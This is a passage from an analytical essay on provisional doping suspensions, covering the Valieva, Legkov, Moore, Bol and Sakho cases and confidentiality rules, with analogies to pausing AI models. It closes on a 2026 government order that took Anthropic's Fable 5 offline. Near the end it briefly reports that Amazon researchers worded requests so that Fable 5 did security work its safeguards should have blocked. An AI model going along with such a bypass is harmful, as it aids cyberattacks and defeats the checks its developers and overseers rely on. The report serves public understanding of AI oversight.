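The panel's last reason was that restoring the suspension could cause irreparable harm, since Valieva could not get the Olympic event back if a later hearing cleared her. Courts often consider irreparable harm when deciding on temporary orders, along with each side's chance of winning and the balance of their interests. According to the law firm Sportlegis, the ISU argued that the panel should not apply this three-part test when deciding whether to lift a suspension. The objection was reasonable, because almost any athlete suspended just before a major event could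 claim irreparable harm. If that were enough to lift a suspension, mandatory suspensions would fail at the events where they matter most.

iNADO's chief executive, Jorge Leyva, raised another objection. The panel did not explain how it had weighed the harm to Valieva against the harm to her rivals, who had a right to compete for results that were final. Organisers could repair some of this. The ISU let a twenty-fifth skater into the final round so that Valieva would not take anyone's place. But the IOC announced that it would hold no medal ceremony if she finished in the top three. She came fourth, so the other skaters received their medals on time.

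On 29 January 2024, almost two years later, CAS banned Valieva for four years from the date of her sample, because she had failed to prove that she did not take the drug intentionally. CAS also disqualified all her results since the sample, including her fourth place. The ISU removed her points from the team event, which moved the United States up to gold, Japan to silver and the Russians down to bronze. The American and Japanese skaters received their medals in Paris that August.

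Lifting Valieva's suspension affected only the women's event. She had competed in the team event before anybody told her about the test, so only a faster laboratory could have prevented the trouble over the team medals. In the women's event, the panel's fear of excluding an innocent skater turned out to be misplaced, given the evidence available in 2024. That does not make the decision wrong in 2022, but it shows the risk to other athletes when a panel gives one competitor the benefit of the doubt.

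### Alexander Legkov: a suspension with an end date

A panel can limit a suspension without lifting it, as happened in Legkov's case. He had won a gold and a silver medal at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. In 2016 the law professor Richard McLaren reported to WADA that Russian officials had run a scheme to protect doped athletes, partly by tampering with urine samples. The international ski federation, FIS, suspended Legkov on 22 December 2016 while the IOC investigated.

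This suspension was optional under FIS's own rules. According to CAS (2017), FIS needed only a "reasonable possibility" that Legkov had broken the rules. That is a lower standard than the balance of probability, but the evidence still had to point to him individually. The panel relied mainly on marks on one of his sample bottles that suggested tampering, and on his name in a list of athletes who were apparently allowed to take a steroid cocktail.

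Getting the suspension lifted was much harder. Legkov had to show that he was not at fault, that the accusation had no reasonable prospect of success, or that other facts made the suspension clearly unfair. Pointing out weaknesses in the evidence was not enough, because investigators might find more evidence before the final hearing. An athlete could therefore be suspended on moderate evidence and remain suspended even if a conviction looked doubtful.

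The panel found that the suspicion against Legkov justified suspending him. But nobody could tell him when the IOC would finish its investigation, and the panel held that an indefinite suspension was disproportionate. It ordered the suspension to expire after 31 October 2017, a little over ten months after it began. FIS could then impose a new one if the facts justified it.

The IOC's disciplinary commission ruled against Legkov on 1 November, the day after his suspension expired. FIS said in a statement carried by the Sports Integrity Initiative that it could not yet suspend him and five other skiers again, because CAS had required a specific allegation with evidence and the IOC had not published its full reasons. FIS later imposed new suspensions. The time limit had worked as intended, because it forced FIS to justify any further suspension.

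On 1 February 2018 CAS overturned the IOC's decision and restored Legkov's Sochi results. He was one of 28 athletes against whom CAS found insufficient evidence. FIS lifted the suspensions the same day (Little, 2018, *Legkov and Seven Other Skiers’ Doping Bans Overturned by CAS*). But the IOC did not invite him to the Winter Olympics that opened the following week.

Legkov would have a somewhat better chance under the 2027 test for mandatory suspensions, because he could argue that the case against him was likely to end in no violation, without having to show that it was hopeless. But the test's four grounds do not include unfairness, which the panel relied on to set the end date. A CAS arbitrator might still limit a long suspension on general principles of proportionality, but it would be safer to write that power into the rules.

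### Predicting the result or comparing the harm

Under the Code's main test, a panel predicts how the case will end. The Valieva panel also considered whether wrongly suspending the athlete or wrongly letting her compete would do more harm. Suppose two rowers have the same positive test and the same explanation, but one has no races for four months and the other has an Olympic final on Sunday. A panel that only predicts the outcome of the case must treat them alike, but one that also compares the harms may let the Olympian compete, because a wrongful suspension would harm her far more.

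But if she has doped, letting her compete would also do more harm to her rivals in an Olympic final than in a minor race. The athlete asking for relief is represented at the hearing, and her loss is easy to picture. Her rivals may not know about the hearing. A panel can therefore easily give too much weight to the athlete in front of it, which is essentially Leyva's complaint.

Prediction lets the panel concentrate on evidence about the alleged violation, and famous athletes don't get special treatment just because they compete in famous events. Its serious limitation is that it uses the same standard of proof whether a mistake would affect a minor race or the main event of someone's career. A good decision needs some estimate of how likely each possible mistake is and how much harm it would do.

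This limitation would matter much more in a dispute about an AI model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. The developer has good evidence against the finding, and the authority handling the dispute thinks the developer has a 45 per cent chance of winning. Under a test like the 2027 Code's, the authority might lift a pause on deployment even though the evaluator is probably right. That standard may be fair to an athlete who could lose a season, but when the possible harm is a deadly attack, the authority should demand much stronger evidence before it lets people use the model again.

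## What happens when a provisional suspension was wrong or lasted too long?

When a provisional suspension was a mistake, the athlete can compete again but can't get back the events they missed. The Code's main remedy for lost time is to subtract it from a later ban, which doesn't help an athlete who is never banned. Athletes who want compensation have to sue. The footballer Mamadou Sakho won damages from WADA for what it told journalists about him, not for the suspension. The tennis player Tara Moore lost a $20 million claim against the women's tour.

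### When the B sample does not confirm the A sample

Article 7.4.5 of WADA's 2027 *World Anti-Doping Code* covers the clearest kind of mistake, a B sample that does not confirm the A sample. The suspension for that finding ends, and an athlete whom organisers have already removed from an event can rejoin it, but only if that is still possible and does not otherwise affect the event. For example, if organisers send a swimmer home before the 100 metres on Monday and her B sample clears her on Thursday, she can enter the 200 metres on Friday, but they will not hold the 100 metres again.

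The value of this right depends on how quickly the laboratory works. In a 2023 case that later reached CAS, the Athletics Integrity Unit suspended an athlete on 9 August, he asked for the B test on 11 August, and he got the result on 15 August. Moore asked for hers on 31 May 2022 and got the result on 5 July. Even the shorter wait would take up most of a week-long championship.

Peter Bol, who holds the Australian 800 metres record, had his suspension lifted this way. A sample he gave in October 2022 tested positive for synthetic EPO, and Athletics Australia had to suspend him when he was notified in January 2023. The suspension ended within weeks, after his B sample gave an atypical result, but the case stayed open and news of it had leaked. According to the BBC's *Peter Bol has provisional doping ban for EPO lifted after B sample*, Sport Integrity Australia stressed that an atypical finding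 was not the same as a negative one and continued investigating.

Sport Integrity Australia then asked a different laboratory and a different expert to analyse Bol's samples. The experts disagreed about whether the result was positive, and the A sample that had led to the suspension was now reported as negative. The agency dropped the case, and WADA committed to reviewing how laboratories handle EPO. The human body makes its own EPO, so a laboratory has to decide whether some of the EPO in a sample is synthetic. Disputes about what an AI model can do are more likely to involve this kind of disagreement over how to interpret a result than a mix-up of samples.

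A B test can reveal some laboratory errors, but it cannot show how the drug got into the athlete. Both bottles hold the same urine, so if an athlete ate contaminated meat, both will test positive. The B samples confirmed the A results for Moore and for Iga Swiatek, whose medicine was contaminated. Counting the B samples that fail to confirm the A result would therefore understate how many athletes are suspended despite doing nothing wrong.

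### Credit for time served

Crediting a provisional suspension towards a later ban makes up for only part of the suspension if the ban is shorter, and for none of it if the panel clears the athlete. Suppose a javelin thrower is suspended for ten months before her hearing. If the panel bans her for three months, she can compete again immediately but has already served seven months too many. If it clears her, she has lost ten months with no ban to deduct them from.

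Simona Halep, a Romanian tennis player and former world number one, was in a similar position to the athlete with the three-month ban. According to LawInSport's *The Court of Arbitration for Sport CAS upholds the appeal*, CAS cut her ban from four years to nine months and counted it from 7 October 2022, when her provisional suspension began. The nine months ran out in July 2023, well before CAS ruled. Credit for the provisional suspension covered her whole ban but could not give back the extra time she had served. The 2027 ground for lifting a suspension once an athlete has served enough time would not help someone in her position if the ban proposed in the charge was four years.

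The Code has a second remedy for slow cases. If the athlete can show that someone else caused substantial delays, the panel may backdate the ban as far as the day the sample was taken. WADA advises panels not to backdate a ban by more than the length of the delay. The athlete forfeits any results from the backdated period. Like credit, this helps only athletes who receive a ban.

### Tara Moore: cleared after 574 days, then banned

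Tara Moore, a British player who once ranked 77th in the world in doubles, gave a urine sample at a tournament in Bogotá on 6 April 2022. It contained two anabolic steroids, boldenone and nandrolone, and the International Tennis Integrity Agency suspended her on 27 May. She blamed Colombian beef and pork. On 22 December 2023, an independent tribunal decided that she was probably right and bore no fault. The tribunal immediately lifted her suspension and that of Barbara Gática, another player at the tournament, according to Sport Resolutions' *International Tennis Integrity Agency v Tara Moore & Barbara Gática*.

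The tribunal had evidence that three of the 21 players tested in Bogotá, about 14 per cent, had boldenone in their samples, compared with a general figure of 0.03 per cent in WADA's data. The tournament had recommended one of the restaurants where Moore ate, and the tennis authorities had not warned players about the meat.

The ITIA appealed over the nandrolone. In *International Tennis Integrity Agency v. Tara Moore*, the CAS award of 15 July 2025, a majority of the panel decided that Moore had not shown that contaminated meat could explain the concentration in her sample. The panel banned her for four years. It gave little weight to her denials, calling protestations of innocence "the common currency of the guilty and innocent". It did not find that she had doped on purpose, but the rules required her to prove that she had not.

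Moore had been free to play since the first decision, because a decision stays in force during an appeal unless the appeal body orders otherwise. But CAS also disqualified her results from that period of nearly 19 months, and she had to forfeit the prize money. CAS had likewise disqualified Kamila Valieva's results after allowing her to skate. The tennis rules allow a panel to let results stand where fairness requires it, but Moore made no submission on this point.

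Winning her first hearing also delayed the end of her ban. CAS explained that a ban it confirms in full runs from the earlier decision, while a ban it imposes on an athlete the first panel cleared runs from its own award. If the tribunal had banned Moore for four years in December 2023 and CAS had confirmed the ban, she could have returned in about May 2026, after credit for her suspension. Instead, she can't return until about December 2027.

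### Where the time went

These are the stages of Moore's provisional suspension, counted from the dates in the award:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension to notice of the B result | 27 May to 5 July 2022 | 39 |
| B result to her explanation for the nandrolone | 5 July to 20 September 2022 | 77 |
| Her explanation to ITIA's formal charge | 20 September 2022 to 13 January 2023 | 115 |
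| Charge to ITIA filing the case with the tribunal | 13 January to 6 April 2023 | 83 |
| Filing to the start of the hearing | 6 April to 14 December 2023 | 252 |
| Start of the hearing to the decision | 14 to 22 December 2023 | 8 |

*An introduction from Karen Moorhouse, CEO of the International Tennis Integrity Agency* (2025) attributes most of the time before the first hearing to Moore's requests for more time. ITIA has an interest in saying so, but the award partly supports the claim. Moore asked for extensions before giving her explanation, and in February 2023 she suggested that ITIA defer the tribunal proceedings. But after she gave her explanation, ITIA took 115 days to complete the next step.

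Even if Moorhouse is right, Moore had good reason to want more time. She needed evidence about Colombian farming, tests on her hair and supplements, and scientists to interpret the results. An athlete can shorten the suspension by rushing the case, but may then lose for lack of evidence. The choice is especially hard for an innocent athlete who does not know where the drug came from.

The time limits do little about this because the firmest ones apply to the stages where the delay was shortest. They allow 20 days to answer a charge and two months to decide after a hearing, and Moore's tribunal took about a week to decide. Most of her suspension came before the hearing, and for that period the Code only requires "a fair hearing within a reasonable time". Her case took about three times as long as WADA's six-month guideline.

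For an athlete, a provisional suspension of this length is hard to distinguish from a punishment. Moore missed nearly 19 months of tennis before anyone ruled on her case. In the same July 2025 bulletin, Moorhouse listed five doping bans of one to 18 months. Moore's provisional suspension was longer than any of them, and it ended when the tribunal decided that she was not at fault. If ITIA had not appealed, she would have served the equivalent of a substantial ban because of a meal she ate.

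Some parts of the Code can shorten a case. A panel may hold a faster hearing around an event, for example on the eve of a championship the athlete hopes to enter. If the athlete, the organisation and WADA all agree, they can also skip the first panel and go straight to a single hearing at CAS. In Moore's case this would have avoided a second round that lasted 18 months, in which both sides asked for extensions. But many athletes will not want to agree to a single hearing, because it gives up one of their two chances to win.

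Neither option limits the suspension itself. CAS did limit the skier Alexander Legkov's suspension, by giving it an end date. An athlete who wants a suspension lifted should apply early. In its summary of the draft case-handling rules, WADA pointed to a comment that an athlete who does not apply in good time may suffer "adverse consequences".

### Can an athlete get compensation?

Article 7.4 of the Code does not provide for any payment to an athlete who was wrongly suspended. Under other articles, organisations may fine athletes who break the rules or recover costs from them. From 2027, an organisation may also have to pay for being too lenient. If it drops a positive test without getting the required independent opinion, or against that opinion, and an appeal then establishes a violation, it must pay the legal fees of whoever appealed. WADA also notes that clean athletes remain free to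 sue a doper for damages.

It is misleading to describe Sakho's case as compensation for a wrongful ban, as is sometimes done. Sakho, then a Liverpool defender, tested positive for higenamine, a fat burner, in March 2016. According to Sky Sports' *Mamadou Sakho WADA apologises to former Liverpool defender over wrongful drugs ban* (2020), he served a 30-day provisional suspension and missed the Europa League final. He also claimed that the suspension cost him a place in France's squad for the 2016 European Championship.

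The dispute was over whether higenamine was banned. WADA's list did not name it, but WADA maintained that it belonged to a listed class of drugs. UEFA, which runs European football, cleared Sakho that July. FourFourTwo's *Palace defender Mamadou Sakho accepts ‘substantial’ damages over drug test error* reports that UEFA's disciplinary body found the substance was not on the list and that WADA's own laboratories were unsure about it. UEFA also criticised WADA for the confusion, according to Stabroek News' *WADA apologises and agrees to pay damages to Sakho for drugs ban*, and WADA rejected the criticism. Sakho's 30-day suspension had ended before UEFA cleared him, and he never played for Liverpool again.

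WADA then sent emails about Sakho to the Daily Telegraph in August 2016 and the Guardian in April 2017. In a preliminary ruling in 2020, the High Court in London decided that both emails meant Sakho was guilty of taking a banned, performance-enhancing drug. According to the law firm Wiggin, the judge also found that the Telegraph email meant Sakho had served his month's suspension voluntarily.

Sakho sued WADA for negligence as well as defamation, according to Simkins' *Sakho v WADA* (2020), and the two sides settled that November. In a statement read in court, WADA accepted that he had not broken UEFA's rules or cheated, and that it should not have made the allegations after UEFA had acquitted him. WADA apologised for the defamatory allegations. 5RB's *Statement in open court in Mamadou Sakho v WADA* reports that he also received "a substantial sum of damages" and his reasonable costs. The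 amount is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it was for the matches he missed. Because the case was settled, other athletes cannot rely on it as a ruling that an anti-doping body must pay for a mistaken suspension.

Moore brought a claim against a different defendant, the Women's Tennis Association, which runs the women's tour. She argued that it knew about contaminated meat in Bogotá and failed to warn its players (Front Office Sports, *Tennis pro sues WTA for 20M*). An arbitrator ruled for the association, and Moore asked a federal court in New York to overturn that decision. Judge Andrew Carter refused in September 2026, finding no legal basis for her claims that the arbitrator had denied her a fair hearing or exceeded their powers (Mills, 2026, *British star serving doping ban has £15m lawsuit against WTA dismissed*). By then CAS had rejected her explanation for the nandrolone,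 so the case does not show how an athlete who remained cleared would have fared.

Athletes who are suspended by mistake have a good case for compensation. The suspension protects everyone else in the competition, and it seems unfair for one innocent person to bear the whole loss. Trying to get damages in the usual way, by proving that somebody was careless, would often fail. Athletics Australia had no choice about suspending Bol, and WADA accepted that Sport Integrity Australia had followed the Code throughout. Compensation for someone like him would have to be available without proof of fault.

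Compensation is hard to set because nobody can know which matches a suspended player would have won. Moore had earned $657,178 in prize money in her career and sought at least 30 times that amount, although her claim covered more than the provisional suspension. Large awards might also make a small national agency reluctant to suspend anyone when suspension is optional. Refunding a cleared athlete's legal and laboratory bills would avoid most of these problems, because the athlete would have receipts, and it would help those who cannot afford to prove their innocence.

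## What is kept confidential before a final decision?

An anti-doping organisation may name an athlete as soon as it has sent notice of a positive test, but the Code does not require it to publish anything until the case is over. Each organisation therefore decides how much to disclose while a case is open. Tennis authorities announce a provisional suspension unless the player gets it lifted quickly. Jannik Sinner did so twice, so the public did not hear about his suspensions for more than four months.

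### Who learns of a positive test first

Under Article 14 of the 2027 Code, the organisation handling the case informs the athlete and, at the same time, the athlete's national agency, the international federation, WADA and anyone else that could appeal against the eventual decision. The notice gives the athlete's name, country, sport and level, the date of the sample and the laboratory's result. Officials in several organisations, often in different countries, therefore know about the test from the first day.

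WADA can approve a delay in notifying one of these bodies. Its example is a highly confidential investigation that might implicate a party due to receive the notice. Investigators who suspect a federation of covering up positive tests, for instance, will not want to warn it.

The bodies that receive the notice may share it only with people who need to know, such as staff at the national Olympic committee or, in a team sport, the athlete's team. Every organisation must have rules for disciplining employees who leak. The same bodies receive updates and a written explanation of how the case ended, and the organisation must record in WADA's database any decision to impose or lift a suspension. WADA therefore knows about a suspension even when the public does not, and can appeal if a panel lifts it too readily.

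### When an organisation may name the athlete, and when it must

Once the notices have gone out, the organisation may publish the athlete's name, the substance, the type of violation and whether the athlete is suspended. It does not have to wait for the B sample.

While the case is open, officials and laboratories may explain the procedure and the science in general terms, but may not comment on its facts. They may respond, however, if the athlete or someone close to the athlete speaks publicly, for example by telling a journalist that the laboratory mishandled the test.

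Publication becomes compulsory once a finding that the athlete broke the rules can no longer be appealed. The anti-doping organisation then has 20 days to publish the athlete's name and sport, the rule broken, the substance and the penalty. This information must stay on its website for a month or the length of the ban, whichever is longer. The 2021 Code has the same 20-day deadline but lists the events that can start it, such as an appeal decision, a waived hearing or a settlement.

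Neither Code requires publication when the athlete is a minor, a protected person or a recreational athlete. Under the 2027 Code, an organisation that chooses to name such an athlete must keep the disclosure proportionate and consider the person's best interests. In exceptional cases it may also consider whether secrecy would damage the credibility of the anti-doping system.

### What happens when the athlete was not to blame

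The largest change for 2027 is that athletes who broke the rules through no fault of their own will get much the same privacy as athletes who committed no violation. The change appears in WADA's comparison of the two texts.

| Outcome | 2021 Code | 2027 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, with some fault | Must publish | Must publish |
| Violation, with no fault | Must publish | Private unless the athlete consents or an exception applies |
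| No violation | May reveal that someone has appealed; needs consent to publish the decision or the facts | Private unless the athlete consents or an exception applies |

The organisation must make reasonable efforts to get the athlete's consent. An athlete who agrees can still insist on removing parts of the decision.

Under the 2027 exceptions, an organisation may explain the outcome without consent if the athlete's name is already public, the athlete has received some penalty, or there are other compelling reasons. The penalty exception could apply quite often, because an athlete who tests positive at a competition automatically loses the result there, even with no fault. The organisation may then say enough to explain the lost result, but it does not have to. A federation that wants to protect its biggest star could therefore keep a no-fault decision private without breaking the Code.

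Each organisation must still publish an anonymous list of its no-fault decisions at least once a year, giving the year, the sport, the rule, the substance and whether anyone has appealed. This could reveal that a sport clears a surprising number of athletes who blame contaminated supplements. But in a small sport, readers may be able to guess who the athletes are.

### Tennis and its "silent bans"

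Tennis used to keep all provisional suspensions private. When a well-known player missed several tournaments with a vague injury, people could suspect a secret ban, and the sport had no convincing way to show otherwise. In August 2016 the International Tennis Federation, which then ran the anti-doping programme, announced that it would publish every provisional suspension. It said accusations of "silent bans" had damaged the sport's image (Tennismash, 2016). The change took effect on 1 September and covered voluntary suspensions as well as mandatory ones (Sports Illustrated, 2016).

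Tennis later began keeping suspensions confidential for players who win an early challenge. ITIA's *What happens in a Tennis Anti-Doping Case?* explains that the agency waits at least ten days before announcing a suspension, and announces it only if the player does not challenge it or the challenge fails. If the challenge succeeds, the player can compete while the investigation continues.

The Sinner and Swiatek cases stayed private under this rule because both players challenged their suspensions in time and won. The public learned of both cases only after the decisions on the players' violations.

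ITIA's *Tennis Anti-Doping Programme 2026* states the deadline more strictly. The agency must announce a suspension promptly once ten UK business days have passed after the player is notified. The tribunal chair can allow up to ten more business days, or longer for good cause, so that the player can send a suspect product to an accredited laboratory. If the suspension is still in force after that, the agency announces it.

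In Swiatek's case, the ten business days would have ended on 26 September 2024, the day she named the contaminated medicine. She would have needed an extension to keep her name out of the news. A full extension would have run until 10 October, six days after the chair lifted her suspension. A player who took a week longer to find the source could easily have missed that deadline.

ITIA does not appear to have changed the general rule since those cases. The anti-doping entries in its *Summary of changes to TACP and TADP 2025* cover only the timetable for hearings. In 2026 it added one exception, under which it does not publish suspensions imposed solely because a player's mental health has delayed the case, according to its *Summary of changes to Tennis Anti-Corruption Program (TACP) and Tennis Anti-Doping Programme*.

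Players under 18 get more confidentiality than adults. ITIA policy is never to announce the provisional suspension of a player under 16 (ITIA, 2022). For players aged 16 and 17, the ITIA decides case by case whether to announce it, considering the player's ranking and welfare, the alleged violation, and whether silence would undermine the sport's integrity.

### What a leak did to Peter Bol

Peter Bol's case shows why an athlete might want this kind of protection. News of his positive A sample came out in January 2023, before the laboratory had tested the B sample. SBS's *Aussie Focus* reported that the B test would normally come before any announcement, but that a leak had prevented this. Athletics Australia said in a statement that month, *Bol returns an Adverse Analytical Finding for rEPO*, that it could confirm the finding only with Sport Integrity Australia's approval, which it had received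 that afternoon. It asked people not to undermine the process with "inappropriate speculation".

By then, the public knew that a laboratory had reported synthetic EPO in Bol's urine but could not know whether a second test would confirm the result. Bol said he was innocent and asked Australians to let the process play out. A few months earlier, he had won a humanitarian award for his work with children's charities. The West Australian reported that he planned to stay away from the Australian of the Year Awards.

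Peter Bol's B sample did not confirm the result, and Sport Integrity Australia eventually dropped the case. The agency said in its *Update on Peter Bol matter* that its legal duties and the Code prevented further comment. Athletics Australia's chief executive, Peter Bromley, expressed the organisation's "dismay that an innocent athlete has had his integrity put into question".

Bol's lawyers argue in Global Sports Advocates' *Sport Integrity Australia's Mishandling of Peter Bol's Case* that the leak unfairly put his career at risk. They were paid to take his side, but it is hard to disagree. An official announcement after the B test would have spared him weeks of suspicion over a result that the test did not confirm.

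Stricter confidentiality rules might not have helped, because somebody had presumably ignored the existing ones. After a leak, an organisation can quickly explain how far the case has got. The Code allows it to confirm the athlete's name, the substance and the suspension, and it can also explain in general terms what a B sample is for.

### Should the public know while a case is open?

The best argument for confidentiality is that publicity is very hard to undo. Even if a panel lifts a suspension quickly, thousands of articles can still link the player's name to a steroid. Even official bodies can mishandle publicity. WADA had to apologise to Mamadou Sakho for emails about him that it sent to journalists after UEFA had cleared him.

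Rivals also have a strong case against confidentiality. A player who loses a semi-final may later discover that her opponent had an unresolved positive test, and that everybody running the case knew. Even if she had known, she probably could not have done much about it, since she had no right to appeal and would have forfeited the match by refusing to play. But she might reasonably feel that the officials had withheld the information for her opponent's benefit.

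Tennis rules protect some of a rival's financial interests even though she is not told about the case. If a player is not suspended and keeps competing during a case, the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) can ask organisers to hand over part of the player's prize money until the case is decided. It can take half if the total is between $7,501 and $27,500, and all of it above that. It returns the money with interest if the tribunal does not order the player to forfeit it. The rival may eventually be better off, but a semi-final she lost to the player will not be replayed.

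Confidentiality also looks less fair when only some players receive it. Tennis365's *ITIA CEO insists ‘rules were respected’ in handling of Jannik Sinner* reports that critics of the Sinner and Swiatek cases objected that both players had been able to compete during the investigations. The agency's chief executive replied that it had followed the rules. That is a good answer to the charge that it applied them with favouritism, but the rules themselves give an advantage to players who can find evidence quickly. A player like Tara Moore, who needs months to build a defence, spends those months publicly suspended, even if a tribunal later accepts her explanation.

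ITIA's *Annual Review 2025* describes a pilot programme, running through 2026, that offers players free legal help at the earliest stage of a case and money for contamination tests where appropriate. This should help lower-ranked players to meet the deadline, though a lawyer cannot recover a supplement bottle that a player has already thrown away.

The tennis rule seems reasonable as long as the sport publishes a full account once a case ends. Sinner and Swiatek had several months of privacy, and then anyone could read the decisions and judge whether the players had received special treatment. The 2027 Code weakens that safeguard. If a player gets a suspension lifted in two days and a tribunal later finds no fault, the public might never learn that there was a case.

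### Can a European agency still publish names?

Even after a final decision, an agency in the European Union must comply with data protection law before it names an athlete. Four athletes challenged such publication in Austria, where the law requires the national anti-doping agency to publish the name, sport, violation and penalty of nearly everyone it bans. A second Austrian body also publishes the substance involved. The law exempts recreational athletes, particularly vulnerable people and whistleblowers, but does not require officials to consider each case individually.

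In September 2025 Advocate General Spielmann advised the European Court of Justice that the Austrian system broke EU law, according to SCL's *Publishing names on internet of athletes* (2025). The Court was more permissive when it decided the case (C-474/24) on 14 July 2026. It held that countries may in principle require publication of professional athletes' names, bans and the reasons for them, provided that the publishing body can first weigh the interests involved.

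In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered two less intrusive alternatives to public naming, leaving out the names or telling only sports bodies, and thought neither would work as well. Public naming deters other athletes and warns sponsors and employers. But the Court also recognised that it can stigmatise people, and that copies may remain online after the agency deletes the original. Where the law's general exceptions do not ensure a proportionate result, an agency must therefore consider the individual circumstances. These should include how serious the violation was and how well known the athlete is, because famous athletes have "a special responsibility".

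If publishing the name of a drug would, combined with other information, reveal something about an athlete's health, the stricter rules for health data apply. For example, naming insulin might reveal that an athlete has diabetes. An athlete who has good reason to expect publication soon can complain to the data protection authority beforehand, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The online publication of the names of professional athletes who have infringed* (2026).

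The Court also limited how long a name may stay online, and its limits conflict with the Code. The Court requires the name to come down when the ban ends, whereas the Code requires at least a month on the website even if the ban was shorter. For a very long ban, the Court would normally want the name removed once the athlete is clearly too old to compete, but the Code requires it to stay up for the whole ban, which could mean for life. However, an organisation does not breach the 2027 Code by withholding information that other laws forbid it to publish. WADA moved this exception into the main text from a comment in the 2021 Code.

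The case has gone back to Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which must apply the ruling to the four athletes. They had all received bans, so the judgment does not settle whether an agency may name someone who is only provisionally suspended. Naming that person would probably be harder to justify. Organisers would still need to know whom to exclude, but the agency could not yet point to an established violation to deter others.

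### An outside check on cases closed in private

Confidentiality is most open to abuse when an organisation wants to drop a positive test without a hearing. In 2021, China's anti-doping agency dropped the positive tests of the 23 swimmers mentioned earlier, blaming contamination in a hotel kitchen. It neither suspended nor named them, and the public found out from press reports in 2024. Article 7.8 of the 2027 Code brings in an outsider, the Independent Review Expert, for such cases.

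As with the ten rowers described earlier, an agency must first notify the athletes and impose any mandatory suspensions. It must also give the expert its full file and send a copy of the request to WADA and everyone else who could appeal. The expert may seek more information before giving a written opinion on whether to depart from the normal process, taking into account the effect on clean athletes.

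The agency still makes the decision and can reject the expert's advice. But it must explain its decision in writing to the bodies that can appeal, and they can appeal directly to CAS. If CAS overturns the decision, it may judge the doping case itself or send it back. An agency that skips the expert or ignores a recommendation to proceed may also face action for breaking the Code if CAS finds a violation.

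The main benefit is that WADA and the other bodies hear about the plan before the agency closes the case, while the evidence is still fresh. The public benefits less, because Article 7.8 does not require anyone to publish the expert's opinion. The procedure also does not cover cases that end in a formal settlement. The expert is meant only for rare cases where most people would consider the normal process unconscionable, so an agency should not use the procedure just because it feels sorry for an athlete.

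### Hiding a name, the evidence or the measure itself

An organisation can tell the public a lot without naming athletes. Readers of the annual lists of no-fault decisions, for example, cannot identify the athletes, but they can count the cases and ask why one sport has so many.

A federation can name a suspended athlete without releasing the evidence. If it announces that it has suspended a cyclist over EPO, rivals know who is suspended and why, but they cannot judge how strong the case is. WADA and the other bodies with a right of appeal can judge this, because they may request the full case file within 15 days of receiving a decision.

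Hiding the suspension itself goes much further, because people cannot question a decision they have never heard of. Tennis may sometimes have no other way to protect a player's identity, since fans could match an anonymous announcement to whoever missed the next tournament. Users of a popular AI model would notice a deployment pause just as quickly, but a training halt could last for months without anyone outside the company knowing.

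## Who can already order an AI model withdrawn, and what happened with Fable 5?

The US Commerce Department and the European Commission both have powers that can take an AI model off the market. Commerce used export controls in June 2026, and within hours Anthropic shut off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful. The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and its officials say they will try talking to companies first.

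### From release to restoration

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations that run critical infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). Two successors followed on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners.

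The law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, apparently because it confuses the model with the Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic disables them for all users. |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. |
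| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide. |

The controls were in force for 18 days, but the public could not use Fable 5 again until the day after they ended, so the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* counts 19 days. Some users of Mythos 5 waited only two weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the 26 June approval covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

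The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account on unnamed sources.

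The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models down. Herrera and Nolan report that the government set a 90-minute deadline then and issued its formal order afterwards, but HSF Kramer describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and it took effect immediately. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

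The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties for breaches, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

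Anthropic cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not ordered, because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship. If Anthropic can now tell which users are American, a second order with the same wording might cut off only non-Americans.

### Why Commerce acted

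Officials gave more than one reason. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other officials focused on the bypass, in which Amazon's researchers had worded requests so that Fable 5 did some security work its safeguards should have blocked.

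David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had dismissed the bypass as minor and refused to fix it. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports Sacks's account and another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

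These reasons apply to different models. A hole in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations. The worry about foreign access fits Mythos 5 better. It would also explain why Mythos 5 came back first, since Commerce could approve its users one organisation at a time. But Lutnick put both models under one order, which made it hard for outsiders to tell what would satisfy him.

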